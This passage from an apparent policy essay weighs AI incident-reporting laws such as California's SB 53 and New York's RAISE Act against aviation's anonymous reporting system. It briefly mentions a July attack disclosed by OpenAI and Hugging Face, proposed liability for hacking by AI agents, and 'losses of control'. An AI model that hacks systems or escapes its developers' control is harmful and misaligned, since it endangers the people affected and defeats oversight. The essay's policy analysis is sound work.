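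A broad safe harbour could leave victims with nothing. Legislators could instead protect a company from government fines for an incident it reported promptly, without limiting private claims. Another compromise, used in American aviation law, is to let people suing for damages use the facts that National Transportation Safety Board investigators collected, but not the Board's conclusions about the cause of the accident.

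### Whether reporting makes anyone safer

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) looks for lessons in nine case studies from safety-critical industries, including how to handle near misses and combine mandatory and voluntary reports. Aviation is the industry people mention most. In December 1974, a TWA jet approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

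In 1976 the United States started the Aviation Safety Reporting System to collect warnings of safety problems. Pilots and air traffic controllers send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes their names and shares what it learns. The Federal Aviation Administration can penalize pilots, but one who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

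People have sent NASA about two million reports, which is good evidence that they will admit mistakes when it is safe to. It is harder to show how many accidents the reports have prevented. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but cockpit warning systems, engines and training have improved too. NASA also warns that voluntary reports can't show how often a problem occurs.

Aviation's system of anonymous incident reporting may not work as well for AI. Thousands of pilots fly the same types of aircraft, so removing a pilot's name from a report usually hides who made the mistake. There are so few frontier developers that a competitor could probably guess which one an anonymous report described. Pilots also report for themselves, whereas SB 53 relies on companies to report incidents that could embarrass them. Whistleblowers may be closer to the aviation model, but SB 53 protects only some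 of them.

SB 53's first year has produced little evidence. California's first summary isn't due until after 1 January 2027, so the public doesn't yet know how many incidents developers have reported. The Hugging Face attack, the year's best-known incident, probably fell outside the law's definition of an incident. Governor Newsom's Executive Order N-9-26 has since directed officials to recommend a new definition that would cover similar losses of control.

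The institute also thinks the reports contain too little detail. A developer can satisfy the law with a dated, "short and plain" account that explains why the event qualifies and says whether the model was in internal use. SB 53 doesn't let the Office of Emergency Services demand a follow-up report or a technical investigation, so the office can't question developers in the way Bovens thinks a forum must be able to. It also can't share a report with other developers that might have the same problem, so they could go unwarned, as TWA's pilots did in 1974. The institute would let the office compel records and testimony, examine the systems involved and publish its findings.

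### Disclosure instead of other duties

Disclosure requirements are relatively easy to pass because they let a company decide what to do about the dangers it discloses. Critics worry that legislators will adopt them instead of requiring companies to be safe, and the history of California's bills gives this worry some support. SB 1047 would have required companies to take reasonable care, but SB 53 does not. An earlier version of SB 53 would also have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the final law doesn't include them.

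New York also scaled back its RAISE Act. eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* described a version that required outside audits and barred companies from deploying models that posed "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The final law includes neither requirement. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that legislators also cut the maximum penalties by 90%. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million.

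This doesn't prove that disclosure displaced the stricter rules, because these states might have passed nothing without the disclosure rules. SB 53 also goes a little beyond disclosure by letting the attorney general penalise a large developer that breaks its own framework, though the developer decides what to commit to in it. Illinois now requires audits, so one state's disclosure law hasn't stopped another from going further.

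Disclosure can also create demand for stricter rules. After OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the July attack, American legislators proposed new liability for hacking by AI agents. The Medicare hack gave Australia's government another reason to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027, according to Information Age. Neither incident caused catastrophic harm, and both became public early enough to learn from.

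The release case is less encouraging because, even if SB 53 covered the attack, the company could publish an honest assessment, refuse to pay for the $400 million precaution and release the model, as long as its own framework allowed this. At Seoul, companies promised to withhold a model whose risk exceeds a stated limit. Making that promise legally binding could do more, but only if someone outside the company could reject both its limit and its risk estimate.
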